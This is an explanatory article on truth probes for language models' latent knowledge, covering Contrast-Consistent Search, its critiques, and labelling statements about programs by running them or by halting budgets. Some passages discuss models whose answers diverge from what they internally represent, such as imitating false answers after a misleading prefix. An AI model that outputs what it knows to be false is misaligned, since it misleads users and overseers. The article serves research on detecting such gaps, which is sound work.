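# Using program execution and test results as ground truth for probes of what a language model knows

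## Truth probes and why they need labels that no person has to judge

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations and scores whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's answers are an unreliable guide to its latent knowledge, which is the information it holds in its activations, whether or not its answers reveal it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for this unreliability. A model that imitates human writing may repeat human mistakes, and a model that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

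Training or checking a probe normally requires statements already labeled true or false, and those labels normally come from people. For statements about computer programs, someone can instead run the program and label each statement according to what happens, even when the program is too complicated for a person to follow. Labels made this way are called execution labels.

### Activations, linear probes and AUROC

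A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the model represents a property such as truth in a simple way, true statements will tend to lie further along some direction than false ones.

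A linear probe looks for such a direction. Write x for the activations at the last token of a statement. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

θ is the list of the probe's weights, which is also the direction. When labels are available, researchers usually find θ by logistic regression, which adjusts these weights until p is high on statements labelled true and low on those labelled false. The language model does not change. Researchers keep probes small because a large classifier might work out the answers by itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the model.

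Even a small probe can succeed by relying on a feature that is merely correlated with truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes two directions in a model's activations. The first is the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. The second is the direction in which the activations of a true statement would have to shift to become those of its negation. The two are the same if truth is uncorrelated with the other features that the model represents, but they can differ if another feature tends to accompany truth.

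Probe scores are also hard to interpret. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues) describes a common pattern in which a model answers perhaps 70% of a dataset correctly while a probe on its activations reaches perhaps 75%. This gap alone does not show that the model represents the correct answer on the extra 5% but outputs a false one, because a probe with access to labels may also have learned what the questions were asking for, or some quirk of the dataset.

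Accuracy, the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly, depends on the cutoff score between "true" and "false". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cutoff because it is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Reversing the probe's direction would turn 0.75 into 0.25, so an AUROC far below 0.5 usually means that the probe is useful but its direction is reversed.

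A high AUROC on programs can be misleading. Easy programming problems have more correct solutions than hard ones, so a probe can rank solutions well just by detecting which problems are easy. Within-problem AUROC removes this effect by comparing only programs that answer the same problem.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels. It starts from contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with a "true" answer and once with a "false" answer. For the question "Is 22+59=237?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". One of the two answers is right, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.

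The members of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. To suppress that difference, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtracts the average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" versions. It then searches for weights that make the sum of two penalties small, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

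The consistency term encodes the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies this rule perfectly, so the confidence term is needed to penalise it. The confidence term alone would be satisfied by a probe that gives 0 to everything, which is also useless, but the consistency term penalises that probe.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
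|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that is confident in "Yes" and a probe that is equally confident in "No" receive the same penalty. Replacing every p with 1 − p only changes the sign of the quantity inside the consistency term, and squaring removes the sign. If the two probabilities add up to one, the confidence term then compares the same two numbers in the opposite order. If they do not quite add up to one, the confidence term changes slightly, but the change depends on whether the sum is above or below one, not on which answer is right. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) introduces a version of this term that is always symmetric, which takes the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).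 With either version, training finds a direction but does not determine which end of it means "true".

Burns and colleagues described a way to tell which end of a probe means "true" without labels, provided that the model can also handle "and" and "or". If the probe places statements A and B at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The end where "A and B" lands is therefore the false end. In their evaluation, they instead tried both orientations on the test set and kept the better one, so the score could not fall below 50%.

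On ten datasets, averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the same models directly, with their answers adjusted to balance the two options, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking and supervised probing, with some help from the choice of orientation. Another experiment came closer to reading what a model does not output. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd question-and-answer examples before each question. When they asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so accuracy may have dropped because the input was odd, not because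 the model imitated false answers.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found the research direction promising but thought that people had got carried away with the results. Schouten and Bloem later raised doubts about the explanation for how CCS works. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b, with thirty random starting points for each of nine datasets. The probes reached 99% or 100% accuracy on the easiest datasets, but averaged 54% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, they averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between starting points. Schouten and Bloem also tested each term of the CCS loss separately. On a dataset of comparisons where full CCS scored 100%, the confidence term alone also scored 100%, while the consistency term alone scored 66%.

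So the rule about negation, which was supposed to single out truth, mattered less than the confidence term, which was supposed to rule out a trivial solution. Schouten and Bloem argue that this is because the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most, and the intended contrast is often one of these in a well-made set of contrast pairs. They also found CCS unreliable on datasets whose pairs fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same dependence. After CCS removes the difference between the two answer templates, it relies on knowledge being the next most salient feature, which it may not be.

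Farquhar and colleagues proved a stronger result, that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency structure of CCS. As an invented example, suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version of a question and 0 to the "No" version when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not. Both penalties are zero on every pair, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The same holds for any other yes/no property of a question. Whether a linear probe can compute such a function in a particular model depends on the activations.

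### How many features behave like truth?

More than one direction in a model's activations could behave like truth. One might represent "this is true" and another "a person would say this is true". Both would flip between the two members of a contrast pair, so a low loss in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is no reason to prefer either.

*How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) argues that the list of candidates for the model's belief should be short. A language model represents what helps it predict text. Whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it true are both useful for that, but whether Bill Gates would think it true is seldom useful unless the prompt asks. Burns proposed finding one direction with a low loss, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the model's own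 belief is among the n candidates found this way, picking it out takes log₂ n bits of information. Burns expected to need one to three bits, which corresponds to two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

Burns hoped to supply those bits without labels, mainly by using questions so hard that no person knows the answer. On these, the probability of "a person would say this is true" should be around 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident one way or the other. A commenter on the post objected that a simulated person could be confident and wrong, especially where people believe they have all the relevant information. Burns answered that researchers can pick questions on which people have no opinion. He presented the scheme as a set of tentative hypotheses and expected some of them to fail.

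Burns also co-wrote a later paper on a label-free method, which does not search for a direction in the activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports an algorithm that elicits skills from a pretrained model and is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions and judging helpfulness. This comparison is possible because human labels exist for all three tasks, and the method is harder to test on questions that people cannot judge.

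Another commenter on Burns's post saw less of a divide between methods with labels and methods without. The commenter argued that label-free methods work when the model represents truth simply enough, and that supervised methods that penalise complexity need nearly the same assumption. Adding any available labels should only make success more likely, but if a probe needs them to perform well, one should probably assume that it has overfitted to peculiarities of its training examples. The commenter therefore valued label-free methods mainly for validation, and was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels or to do the reverse. Burns basically agreed about validation but could not see what the reverse would look like, since finding that a supervised probe is also consistent would add little information. His objection does not apply to training on consistency and then using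 labels to choose among the resulting probes.

All of this is much easier if there really are few candidates, but one sceptic in the same discussion thought there could be astronomically many. Imagine a toy model whose activations have d dimensions, one for each fact. Stating fact j puts a 1 in dimension j and zeros elsewhere, and denying it puts a −1 there instead. Now take any list of d weights, each either 1 or −1. Fact j's score is the j-th weight, and its denial gets the opposite score, so all 2^d possible lists treat statements and their negations consistently. Ten dimensions already give the 1,024 candidates of Burns's generous case, and with 300 dimensions it would take 300 bits to single one out.

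The sceptic expected real models to store facts in groups rather than in this way, for instance the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each combination of groups could then form a candidate, so a few thousand candidates would be an optimistic estimate. Another commenter replied that a model cannot compute more features than its parameters allow. The sceptic answered that CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model uses it. That seems right about CCS as published. It is a weaker objection to a search limited to features the model really computes, but nobody in the discussion had a procedure for such a search. The sceptic added that even a very long list of candidates could be manageable, because thousands of bits would distinguish an enormous number of them. A perfectly reliable true/false label supplies at most one bit, and an imperfect label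 less.

### Labels from running code

Human labels are badly suited to making this choice. On questions that people answer correctly, "this is true" and "a person would say this is true" fit the labels equally well. On questions that people get wrong, the labels match "a person would say this is true", because they record what people say. A researcher who keeps the candidate that agrees best with the labels will therefore end up with a predictor of the labeller, and collecting more labels from people of the same ability will only make this more certain.

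To separate the candidates, we need questions that people misjudge or cannot judge, and trusted labels, meaning labels reliable enough to train, check or choose a probe. Code offers both. Consider a function that repeatedly halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1, and then returns the number of steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. Hardly anyone could see that by reading the function, and working it out by hand takes 111 operations, any of which could go wrong. A computer finishes in a fraction of a second, and it can run a program of several thousand lines without anyone fully understanding the code.

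Even with accurate labels, a probe may have nothing to find. Burns and colleagues pointed out that their method requires a model that can evaluate a statement and does so while reading it. A model that has not worked out the number of steps from 27 has no latent knowledge of it.

Execution can label three kinds of statement. We can check a claim about a program's output, such as "This call returns 111", by making the call and comparing the result. We can check a claim about running time, such as "This program halts within 200 steps", by running the program until it stops or reaches its step or time limit. We can check a claim about a change to existing code, such as "This patch passes its tests", by applying the patch and running the test suite.

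Each of these statements describes what a run did, but whether a program is correct also depends on what the person who asked for it intended. Suppose that person wanted to know how many numbers the sequence from 27 to 1 contains, counting both ends. The answer is 112, but the function returns 111. The statement "this call returns 111" is true and its label is accurate, even though the function is wrong. Running it again will not expose the mistake, because the mistake is that the output doesn't match the request. Tests contain part of the request, as a list of inputs and expected outputs. A run can show that a program agrees with that list, but the list may be incomplete or mistaken.

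## Labelling statements about what a program outputs

A statement about a program's output is the easiest kind to label, because running the program once shows whether the statement is true. It is harder to write false statements that look as plausible as the true ones, and to choose programs whose output the model might know.

### From a program to labelled statements

The procedure starts with a program and an input. Researchers can collect programs that people have written, such as solutions to programming contests, or generate new ones. The halving-and-tripling function looks like this in Python:

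```python
def f(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

The researcher picks an input, say 7, and runs f(7) in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the program's time and memory and blocks its access to the network and to outside files. The sandbox matters most when a model wrote the program, because perhaps no one has read the code. During the run, n takes the values 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is 16 steps, so the function returns 16. Starting from 27, it returns 111. The researcher records the returned value, its type, anything the program printed, any error that stopped it and the Python version.

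The researcher uses this record to write a true statement, "f(7) returns 16", and one or more false ones, such as "f(7) returns 17". A short script can label each statement by comparing its number with the recorded value.

The last step is to balance the classes. With one true and three false statements for every call, a probe that always answers "false" would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the numbers were equal. In contrast pairs, half of the questions should propose a wrong value, so that "Yes" and "No" are equally often correct. If every question proposes the correct value, as in "Does f(7) return 16?", the right answer is always "Yes", and a probe trained on the labels can succeed by detecting that word. All statements about one program should also go into either the training data or the test data, so that the probe is tested only on programs it wasn't trained on.

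### False statements that are hard to spot

For starting numbers below 30, the function never returns more than 111. If the false statements contain random numbers up to 1,000, a probe can classify most of them correctly by detecting large numbers. Better false statements resemble the mistakes that a person or a model would make.

One source of such mistakes is mutation, a technique from software testing that makes one small change to a program. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, changed programs by replacing a plus with a minus, for instance, or a 1 with a 0. They kept only mutated programs that ran without error on the chosen input and gave a different output from the original. If several remained, they took the one whose run covered the most similar lines of code, so that the change did not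 make the program trivial. A few changes to the halving-and-tripling function show what this can produce:

| Change | Result of f(7) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| The loop stops at 2 instead of 1 | 15 |
| The counter starts at 1 instead of 0 | 17 |
| Even numbers are divided by 4 instead of 2 | 5 |
| Odd numbers become 3n − 1 instead of 3n + 1 | None, because n cycles through 7, 20, 10, 5 and 14 |

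Someone who miscounts by one would answer 15 or 17, so these values make good false statements about the original function. The last change gives no value, and a time limit in the sandbox removes it.

Mutation can also make every number appear in both true and false statements. Suppose a modified function counts each tripling as two steps. Starting from 27, there are 41 triplings and 70 halvings, so the modified function returns 152 instead of 111. The two programs and the two numbers make four statements:

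| | "f(27) returns 111" | "f(27) returns 152" |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | True | False |
| Modified function | False | True |

Neither the program nor the number predicts the label on its own. A linear probe cannot classify all four combinations correctly by adding a score for the program to a score for the number, because 111 must score higher than 152 for the original function and lower for the modified one. If a linear probe does classify all four correctly, the model must have combined the program and the number before the probe read its activations.

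A model asked what a mutated program outputs may also give the original program's output, a mistake Yang and colleagues call error reversion. DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a model from 2023, predicted the output of common list functions correctly 85.4% of the time. On mutated versions it was right 31.6% of the time and gave the original function's output 55.5% of the time. A person who recognises the function and skims the code could easily make the same mistake, so statements that attribute the original output to the mutated program help to separate what is true from what a person would say is true.

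Researchers can also use the model's own wrong answers as convincing false statements. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of short Python functions, gives the example of a function that strips any trailing "a"s from a string and then any trailing "e"s. For the input "xxxxaaee", GPT-4 answered "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first operation removes nothing. If a dataset contains only questions the model gets wrong, the false statement always matches the model's answer and the true one never does, so a probe could learn to call a statement true whenever the model would not have given that answer. The dataset should therefore include questions that the model answers correctly.

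A false statement can have the right characters but the wrong type, such as "f(7) returns the string '16'" when f(7) returns the integer 16. To label "f(7) returns 16.0" as false, the labelling script must compare types as well as check equality, because Python treats the integer 16 and the decimal number 16.0 as equal.

Another check is to change how a program looks without changing what it does. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) describes a test that makes such changes to existing benchmark programs and runs the new versions to confirm that they still pass all the original assertions. The execution labels stay the same, so a probe that tracks truth should give both versions similar scores if the model understands both.

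### Fresh programs and control over difficulty

Many webpages and books mention that 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1 in the Collatz sequence, so a model may remember it. Remembered facts count as latent knowledge, but they are of little use for choosing between candidate features, because a feature that tracks what a well-read person would say would fit them as well as one that tracks the truth.

Memorisation is also a problem with public benchmarks. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that accuracy on CRUXEval fell after changes that barely affected how hard the programs were to follow, and presents this as a strong sign that models had memorised leaked benchmark problems. Using contest solutions from after a model's training cutoff avoids exact copies, but Yang and colleagues suspect this is not enough, because newly written human code still follows common patterns.

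They therefore generated programs from a small language made of list operations, conditions and maps, which apply an operation to every element of a list. A sampler chose the pieces at random, and a translator turned the result into Python. With so many possible combinations, a model is unlikely to have seen any particular program. DeepSeek-Coder 33B correctly predicted the outputs of these programs 45.8% of the time before mutation and 45.5% after. On familiar list functions, mutation lowered the same model's accuracy from 91.7% to 37.3%. The random programs were harder, but the model had no familiar version to rely on.

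A generator also lets the researcher choose how hard the programs are. One way is to vary the number of steps, which nested loops multiply. Three nested loops of 20 passes each run their innermost line 8,000 times. Another is to vary the size of the state, meaning all the values the program holds at one time. The halving-and-tripling function has only two variables, while a program that sorts 50 numbers holds at least 50 values. Functions can also be chained. The prompts in *Playing Psychic* (2026) pass the output of one CRUXEval function to a second, and at the highest level pass the second function's output to a third.

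A label is no less certain when the program's run is hard for a person to follow. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contest program that loops once for each character in a string of zeros and ones. A person can follow the run on paper when the string has five characters, but few people could when it has 1,002 and the program prints 251502. The computer produces both labels in the same way.

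The length of a run, the size of the program's state and the number of branching paths in the code are only a rough guide to what a model will find hard. Chen and colleagues asked models about 2,397 pairs of Python runs. Both runs in a pair used the same program, but one had an input that made it run longer. Switching to the longer run turned 528 correct answers wrong and 147 wrong answers correct, but the inputs also differed in their values and in the branches the program took. After adjusting for the type of question, the model and the source of the program, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the length of the run multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). The factor for state size was even closer to 1, and the number of branching paths had no consistent link with errors. A researcher who wants questions of a given difficulty should therefore try them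 on the model first.

### How well models predict outputs without running code

Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval to test whether models could follow simple programs. They prompted Meta's Code Llama 34B to write functions that used a given operation from Python's standard library, along with five inputs for each, and ran the functions to get the outputs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input–output pairs. They then filtered for problems that a good programmer could work out in a minute or so without writing things down. Functions had to have 75 to 300 characters, finish within two seconds and avoid decimal arithmetic, imports and random behaviour. They drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines from those that remained.

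In the output task, a model reads a function and an input and predicts the result. The prediction is correct if an assertion that the call equals the predicted value passes in Python. GPT-4 got 63% right when it answered directly and about 82% when it reasoned step by step first. The best open model got 44% when it answered directly. Gu and colleagues left out programs that people would find hard, so a dataset for probes would need looser filters, but it could still follow their steps of generating, running and filtering programs.

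Newer models have nearly solved problems of this size when they can reason at length. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini predicted 99.9% of outputs correctly on the mutated list functions and 98.7% on the randomly generated programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) compares accuracy on the original inputs of 684 CRUXEval functions with accuracy on ten new inputs for each function. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 99.4% on the new ones. GPT-5.2 also scored 99.1% on the original inputs but dropped to 79.6% on the new ones, and it got all the inputs right for only 56% of the functions. The study used each model's default settings, so part of the difference may come from how much reasoning those settings allow.

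Chen and colleagues used longer programs, with 400 cases drawn from contest solutions, textbook algorithms and one routine from a software library. For each case, they asked for the final output on a shorter and a longer run. They also asked for the values of certain variables partway through a loop of the longer run, and again just after that loop ended. The models had no tools and could not run code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with and without extended reasoning:

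| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
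| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across all four kinds of question, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning "off", which here meant the provider's minimal setting. The library routine was much harder than the rest. The best model answered 6 of its 120 questions correctly, and the others answered none correctly. Even strong models that reason at length therefore cannot reliably answer questions about some programs.

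*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) presents the Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model with public weights, trained specifically to simulate program execution. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded a trace of the local variables before and after each line. CWM learned to predict these traces, alternating between the next line to execute and the resulting values. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the states in its predicted traces matched the real ones exactly. In an experiment with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%.

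Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined where CWM still fails. Long traces can exceed the model's output token limit, and strings cause a disproportionate share of the other errors. Rahmani chained string functions that CWM handled with an average accuracy of 95.3% when each appeared alone. If errors were independent, accuracy on a chain of five would be about 79%, but CWM scored 25%. It scored 100% on chains of five with numbers, lists and other data types, although each type had only ten test cases. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenisation, since the same characters can split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. A probe's failure on string programs may therefore come from a gap in the model's understanding of strings.

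### Answers that need written reasoning

Most of the high scores above come from models that write out many steps before they answer, but a probe usually reads the last token of a bare statement, when the model may not have worked out the answer yet.

CWM's accuracy on CRUXEval output questions varied widely with the way it answered. It got 94.3% right when it reasoned in ordinary language, 87.7% when it wrote out the full execution trace, and 66.6% when it answered directly. When Meta's team used the trace format but made the model skip to the return value, it got 58.1%. For roughly a quarter of the questions, then, CWM could work out the answer but did not produce it immediately.

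This does not prove that the activations lacked the answer in those cases, since a model might represent something that it fails to output. But a model can only do a limited amount of computation while reading a statement once. CWM has 64 layers, and each layer can only build on the results of earlier ones. Verifying "f(27) returns 111" by simulation would take 111 operations, each depending on the one before, which is hard to fit into 64 layers unless the model has found a shortcut or memorized the number. Checking a given value can be easier than producing it, because the model may be able to rule out an impossible value without computing the right one, but this does not help with a false answer that is off by one.

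If a probe cannot tell "f(27) returns 111" from "f(27) returns 112", the probe may have missed what the model knows, or the model may never have worked out the answer. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model can do without writing out intermediate steps. Direct answers give some indication, since a model that usually answers a type of question correctly at once must have the information available. Questions that the model gets wrong even after long reasoning are poor for finding latent knowledge.

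The questions in between, which a model answers correctly only after reasoning, are the hardest to handle. If the researcher applies the probe after the model has reasoned, the model has the answer available, but the answer also appears in the text. If the reasoning ends with "so the result is 16", the probe may only detect whether the statement matches that line, and it would then agree with the reasoning even when the reasoning was wrong. Rahmani found that in tests where CWM had to track a long series of reassignments, its errors usually began when it wrote down the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, CWM still tracked the values with 90% accuracy after 128 steps.

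Labelling the intermediate steps as well can help show how far the model follows the program. For example, n is 34 after three passes through the loop of f(7). If we record n and the counter on every pass, we can write a true statement about each pass. If a probe works on statements about the first few passes but not on later ones, this suggests that the model can follow the program only through those first passes. Chen and colleagues also asked models about values inside a loop, but they tested the models' answers, not their activations.

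### What the label depends on

The result of a run depends on the conditions under which the program ran. In Python 2, 7/2 gives 3, while in Python 3 it gives 3.5. Decimal arithmetic adds smaller differences, because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. Through version 3.11, summing a list of ten copies of 0.1 in Python gave 0.9999999999999999, and since version 3.12 most installations give 1.0. "The sum is 1.0" is therefore false on one machine and true on another. A researcher can avoid such cases, as Gu and colleagues did by excluding decimal arithmetic, or name the version in the statement and say how many digits must match. Separately, repeated runs of the same program can disagree, and Chen and colleagues removed two programs from their benchmark for this reason.

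The word "output" can mean either the text a program prints or the value a function returns. If the last line of the halving-and-tripling function were `print(steps)` instead of `return steps`, f(7) would display 16 but return None, Python's marker for "no value". "The output of f(7) is 16" would then be true in the first sense and false in the second. Printing also hides types, since the number 16 and the string '16' look the same on the screen. A statement such as "In Python 3.12, f(7) returns the integer 16" is much less ambiguous.

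Strings and complex objects need an agreed written format. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of code models, reports that models often fail to reproduce the expected form of string literals in Python and do better in Java, whose syntax is stricter. For objects from real-world code, *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) describes prompts that show the object's structure with the values removed, so the model only has to fill them in. Chen and colleagues used different matching rules for different groups of programs. A uniform rule that ignored only spaces around the answer would have changed the verdict on 17 of their 11,151 graded responses. These cases are few, but each one gives a probe a wrong label for reasons unrelated to what the model knows about the program.

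Some calls return no value because they raise an exception, an error that stops the program. For example, f("7") raises a TypeError because its argument is a string instead of a number. Gu and colleagues discarded such cases, but Spiess and colleagues recorded each exception's type and message. A statement can then say "f("7") raises a TypeError". Naming the type is safer than quoting the message, whose wording can change between versions. Models were much worse at predicting exceptions than ordinary outputs. GPT-5.2 named the right exception 14.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano 72.0%. The prompt asked them to complete an assertion about a returned value, which may have led them to make up a value. Likewise, if every statement in a probe dataset has the form "f(x) returns y", little in the input indicates that the call might fail.

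A program that runs past the sandbox's time limit has no output to record. Spiess and colleagues stopped each run after five seconds and treated a timeout as another kind of exception, assuming the program was stuck in an infinite loop or recursion. The assumption would be correct for f(0) in the halving-and-tripling function, because half of zero is zero and n never reaches 1, but not for a slow program that would have finished after six seconds.

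## Labelling whether a program halts within a budget

A timeout shows that a program did not finish within the limit, but not whether it is in an infinite loop or just slow. A timed-out run can therefore label the statement "this program halts within the limit" as false, but it cannot label the statement "this program eventually halts".

### Three statements about halting

The claim "This program halts within B steps" depends only on the program's first B steps, where B is the budget. To label it, we run the program for up to B steps and mark the claim true if the program stops and false if it doesn't.

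The statement "this program halts on this input" sets no limit on the number of steps. It is true if the program stops, but if the program is still running after B steps, the statement may be true or false, however large B is.

"This program halts on every input" is harder still, because a run covers one input and there are usually too many to try. Showing that it is true takes a proof. Here is how the three statements apply to the halving-and-tripling function f, counting each pass through the loop as one step:

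| Statement | Label | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| f(27) halts within 200 steps | True | A run, which stops after 111 steps |
| f(27) halts within 100 steps | False | The same run, which is still going after 100 steps |
| f(27) halts | True | The same run |
| f(0) halts | False | An argument: half of zero is zero, so n never changes |
| f halts on every positive integer | Unknown | Nothing so far |

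The label in the fourth row is justified because n returns to an earlier value when f(0) runs. The next value of n depends only on the current one, so the function must repeat itself forever. A timeout would not have shown this. Running a program and checking for repeated states can sometimes prove that it never halts. The check has to ignore variables that do not affect the loop, such as the step counter in f, which keeps growing.

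The last row is the Collatz conjecture, from 1937. Every starting number that anyone has tried reaches 1, and Terence Tao published a proof in 2019 that covers "almost all" numbers under certain conditions, according to Exame's *O 'meme' matemático que já consumiu gerações de pesquisadores* (2026). Partial results like these do not label statements about particular numbers. For example, Lech Mazur claims in a 2026 manuscript on ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics, that a fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. That limit is 34 steps for 27, which takes longer and so is not in that share.

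Even a proof that a computer has checked can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, announced an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. The proof was meant to show that some number never reaches 1, without identifying one. Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept a plainly false statement. The cause was a bug in Lean's core, which its developers fixed within days, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026).

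### Turing's argument and why a budget escapes it

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the code of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own code. If H returns "halts", D loops forever, and if H returns "never halts", D halts. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist.

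The trick fails when there is a budget. Suppose H now runs a program for up to B steps and returns whether it halted. We build D as before and run it on its own code. Simulating B steps of D takes D at least B steps, so D is still running the simulation when the budget runs out. H returns "no" and D then halts, but D has taken more than B steps, so H was right and there is no contradiction.

Turing's result rules out a single method that settles every case, but people can still settle particular cases, such as f(0).

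### How a small budget can mislead

For programs of a fixed length, some budget is large enough that any program still running when it runs out will never halt. Only finitely many programs have that length, so one of those that halt takes the longest. However, no algorithm can compute such a budget for every length, as Calude and Stay explain in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*.

Mathematicians have nonetheless worked this out for some very small Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under its head determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if the tape starts with only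 zeros. Any such machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt.

S(4), the largest number of steps that a four-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape, is 107. In a 1983 competition in Dortmund, the winning five-state machine ran for 134,467 steps before halting. Suppose a researcher had then set a budget of one million steps, more than seven times the record, and labelled every machine still running as "never halts". In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The researcher would have labelled that machine incorrectly, when the correct label was "does not halt within one million steps".

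Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no halting five-state machine beats this record, so S(5) = 47,176,870. Their proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote and ran it in Coq, another system for checking proofs. The halting machines were easy, since a computer can run all of them to the end. Most of the work went into proving that the others never halt, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no one could discover the repetition just by running it step by step.

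A timeout after 47,176,870 steps proves that a five-state machine started on a blank tape never halts. Blanchard and colleagues have published the list of these machines with their halting status. This list could provide many trusted labels for whether a machine ever halts, although a language model may have trouble following such machines.

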